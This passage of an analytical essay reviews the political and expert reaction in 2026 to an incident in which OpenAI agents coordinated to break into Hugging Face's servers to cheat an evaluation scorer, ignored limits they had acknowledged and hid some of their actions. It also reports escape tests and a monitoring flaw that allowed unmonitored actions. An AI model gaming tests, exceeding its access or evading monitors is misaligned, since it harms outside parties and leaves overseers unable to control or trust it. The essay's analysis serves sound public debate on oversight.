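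A revised version of a third bill, the FRONTIER Act, comes closer. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that it would expand reporting of safety incidents and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. The two parties' sponsors had not yet agreed on the changes.

Australia has gone furthest in principle. Its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including one for a regulator that can test models and punish companies, and will consider making it a crime to fail to prevent an AI system from causing such harm. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the Medicare intrusion broke no existing law and that police had opened no investigation. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* says the reforms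 will be part of a bill planned for 2027.

American politics also shifted. In an exit poll from November's midterm elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Because the question combined AI with data centres, many of those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills. A new House caucus on AI safety has 26 founding members, seven of them Republicans, and cites the July break-in as a reason for forming (Smalley, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, 2026). The Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but Donald Trump, who opposes most restrictions on the industry, can veto their bills.

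### The dispute of September 2026

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, gave the most alarming interpretation by anyone who had studied the transcripts. Futrelle quotes her as saying that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This is an estimate of how close the incident came to a takeover, not of how likely a takeover is, and it depends on how one measures closeness. The agents coordinated in large numbers, ignored limits they had acknowledged, and tried to conceal some of their actions. Nothing they did showed that AI could run power stations, make chips or manage without people. One could say that more than half the ingredients of a takeover were present or, weighting them by difficulty, that nearly all the work remained.

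Cotra's practical argument doesn't depend on the 50% figure. She fears that later groups of agents will cover their tracks better, and that companies might hide what they find, so people may not get another warning this clear. The Hugging Face case offers some support, because the public learned of the attack from its victim five days before OpenAI came forward. Platformer notes that nothing required OpenAI to publish so much detail.

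Futrelle compares the disclosures to cockroaches, because anyone who sees one should expect many more. When he wrote this in mid-September, companies had acknowledged only a handful of cases, and the later figure of more than 100 notified organisations suggests he was right. He concludes that governments should regulate aggressively. The count is strong evidence for compulsory reporting, but weaker evidence on whether any particular restriction on AI development would help.

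Philip Ball, writing in Prospect, objects to who gets to interpret such events. He thinks the industry has been allowed to set the terms of debate, so journalists treat anyone who builds AI as an authority on human extinction and put critics in a "sceptics box". He accepts that AI already does serious harm through misinformation, the theft of creative work and the concentration of power in a few companies. He cites the science-policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, who fears that rules designed for an imagined future will distract from governing the technology people have now.

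This is a strong objection to the way the press handled Hubinger's 10%, because training a model gives a researcher no special knowledge of how governments, armies or economies would respond to it. It is a weaker objection to the evidence from the break-ins, which includes server records, an outside victim and a government angry with OpenAI. The two concerns also compete less than Stilgoe suggests. A rule requiring companies to report break-ins by their agents would govern present technology and also help people who worry about a takeover.

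The technology writer Andrew Sharp calls the September discussion absurd and irresponsible in *Some of All Fears* (Sharp, 2026), the harshest attack on it. He says the damage at Hugging Face was very limited and that AI leaders assume people will be powerless to intervene. He argues that nuclear launches need several people, large banks keep backups that are disconnected from the internet, and biological weapons are hard to make. He also lists earlier alarms, including the fear in 2019 that GPT-2, a primitive language model by today's standards, was too dangerous to release.

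Sharp is right about the damage, and his examples of safeguards are more useful than his description of some people he disagrees with as "crazy". But the safeguards protect against different things. A disconnected backup lets a bank restore its records, but it cannot recover stolen data or stop an attack on somebody else. The agents' aims also limited the harm. They used their wide access to Hugging Face's systems to look for clues about a test, and the next group of agents may have a more harmful aim.

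One of the warnings he mocks is at least testable. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If no such attack becomes possible by then, it will count against Amodei, though it would be hard to tell whether an attack had been possible if none happened.

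In October the journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) argued in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that the press had repeated an industry story about powerful machines. Higgins says that OpenAI hadn't properly restricted its agents, which then followed a logical path to an outside server. Both claims seem true, but agents can be poorly restricted, follow a logical path, and still hack a server.

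Higgins's warning about credulity seemed more justified in November, when computer failures disrupted air travel, a large bank and Microsoft. After a summer of real AI incidents, the Homeland Security secretary repeated an acquaintance's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible, though he also said he was 98% certain that there had been no cyberattack. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators attributed the failures to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

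### How the earlier expectations fared

People reacted once they could see the harm, as Schubert's idea of sleepwalk bias would suggest. Companies searched their records, politicians wrote bills, and in an AP-NORC poll in September 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. But by 4 December, 136 days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of Congress still had no clear consensus on what a law should contain (AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026)). Attention was growing faster than regulation, as it had since Barnett made his forecasts. Four and a half months is a normal time for a legislature to argue about a new problem, but it is a large part of the time available if Amodei's dates are right.

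The evidence is mixed on whether ordinary safety practice, of the kind Joshua Achiam recommended, would be enough. OpenAI had useful precautions but had not applied them to these tests. It later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. It also says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This second claim needs some caution because OpenAI improved its monitoring after the attack, and detecting the attack that prompted the improvements is easier than detecting a new one.

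Even a hundredfold reduction in risk may be too little when a company runs so many agents. Suppose it launches 20,000, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of starting a break-in. About 20 will start one. If precautions cut the chance to one in 100,000, the chance that at least one agent starts a break-in is still 18%, rising to 63% over five tests of that size. One agent may be enough, since agents at OpenAI recruited others. The controls Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, such as monitoring and limits on access, therefore look necessary, and the July attack shows how easily a leading company can leave gaps in them.

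OpenAI's pauses count against the strongest claim about competition, that it prevents any company from holding back, but they are much weaker evidence that companies would hold back for long. The two pauses lasted about 25 days together. If OpenAI had stopped all progress for that time while its rivals doubled their models' capability every four months, it would have fallen about 13% behind, and it stopped only part of its work. At that rate, a year's pause would leave it with an eighth of its rivals' capability. Trump also showed how rivalry can discourage restraint even in a country that thinks it is winning. He said America was ahead of China "by a lot" and gave this as a reason not to slow down, although a large lead would make it easier to slow down without falling behind.

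Governments responded mostly to what had embarrassed them. Australia moved towards binding rules within two months of OpenAI's email. The United States, which could regulate the companies most directly, relied on a voluntary accord. A new Congress had not yet met, so this does not show that American politicians cannot act, but the first months were evidence against the expectation that visible harm would produce prompt federal regulation.

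### What a contained incident can show

Hugging Face detected the attack and said it had contained it, but the defenders' work was not the only reason so little harm followed. Wijk and colleagues found that activity against Hugging Face fell sharply in part because many agents' runs had ended, including those of the main coordinators, and in part because the attack was revealing nothing useful about the scorer. According to a passage of their report quoted in SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, the agents also got in one another's way and had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. More capable agents might lack these weaknesses.

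People who disagree about superintelligence would mostly have expected the same outcome from agents this capable. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that people could control much stronger systems. If people could, they expect a break-in like this one to end without disaster 95% of the time, and if not, 85% of the time. Learning that it ended without disaster should raise their confidence that people could control those systems only from 50% to 53%.

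The break-in itself is also evidence, and it counts against control succeeding. If the same person had thought such an event 30% likely if control succeeds and 50% likely if it fails, the two pieces of evidence together would lower their confidence in control to about 40%. These numbers are invented, but any reasonable ones would give a fairly small change, because the incident tested today's agents and the dispute is about much stronger ones. The incident also took place entirely on computers, so it is barely relevant to Fukuyama's doubts about what intelligence can achieve in the physical world.

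Deliberate tests can come closer to answering the disputed question, because testers can keep trying better agents against the same defences. Before OpenAI resumed training in October, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents escaped and reached the internet, but OpenAI said they had found no easy route that also hid their activity from its monitors. Earlier in the year, a separate review by METR and Redwood had found a flaw that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not checked the fixes.
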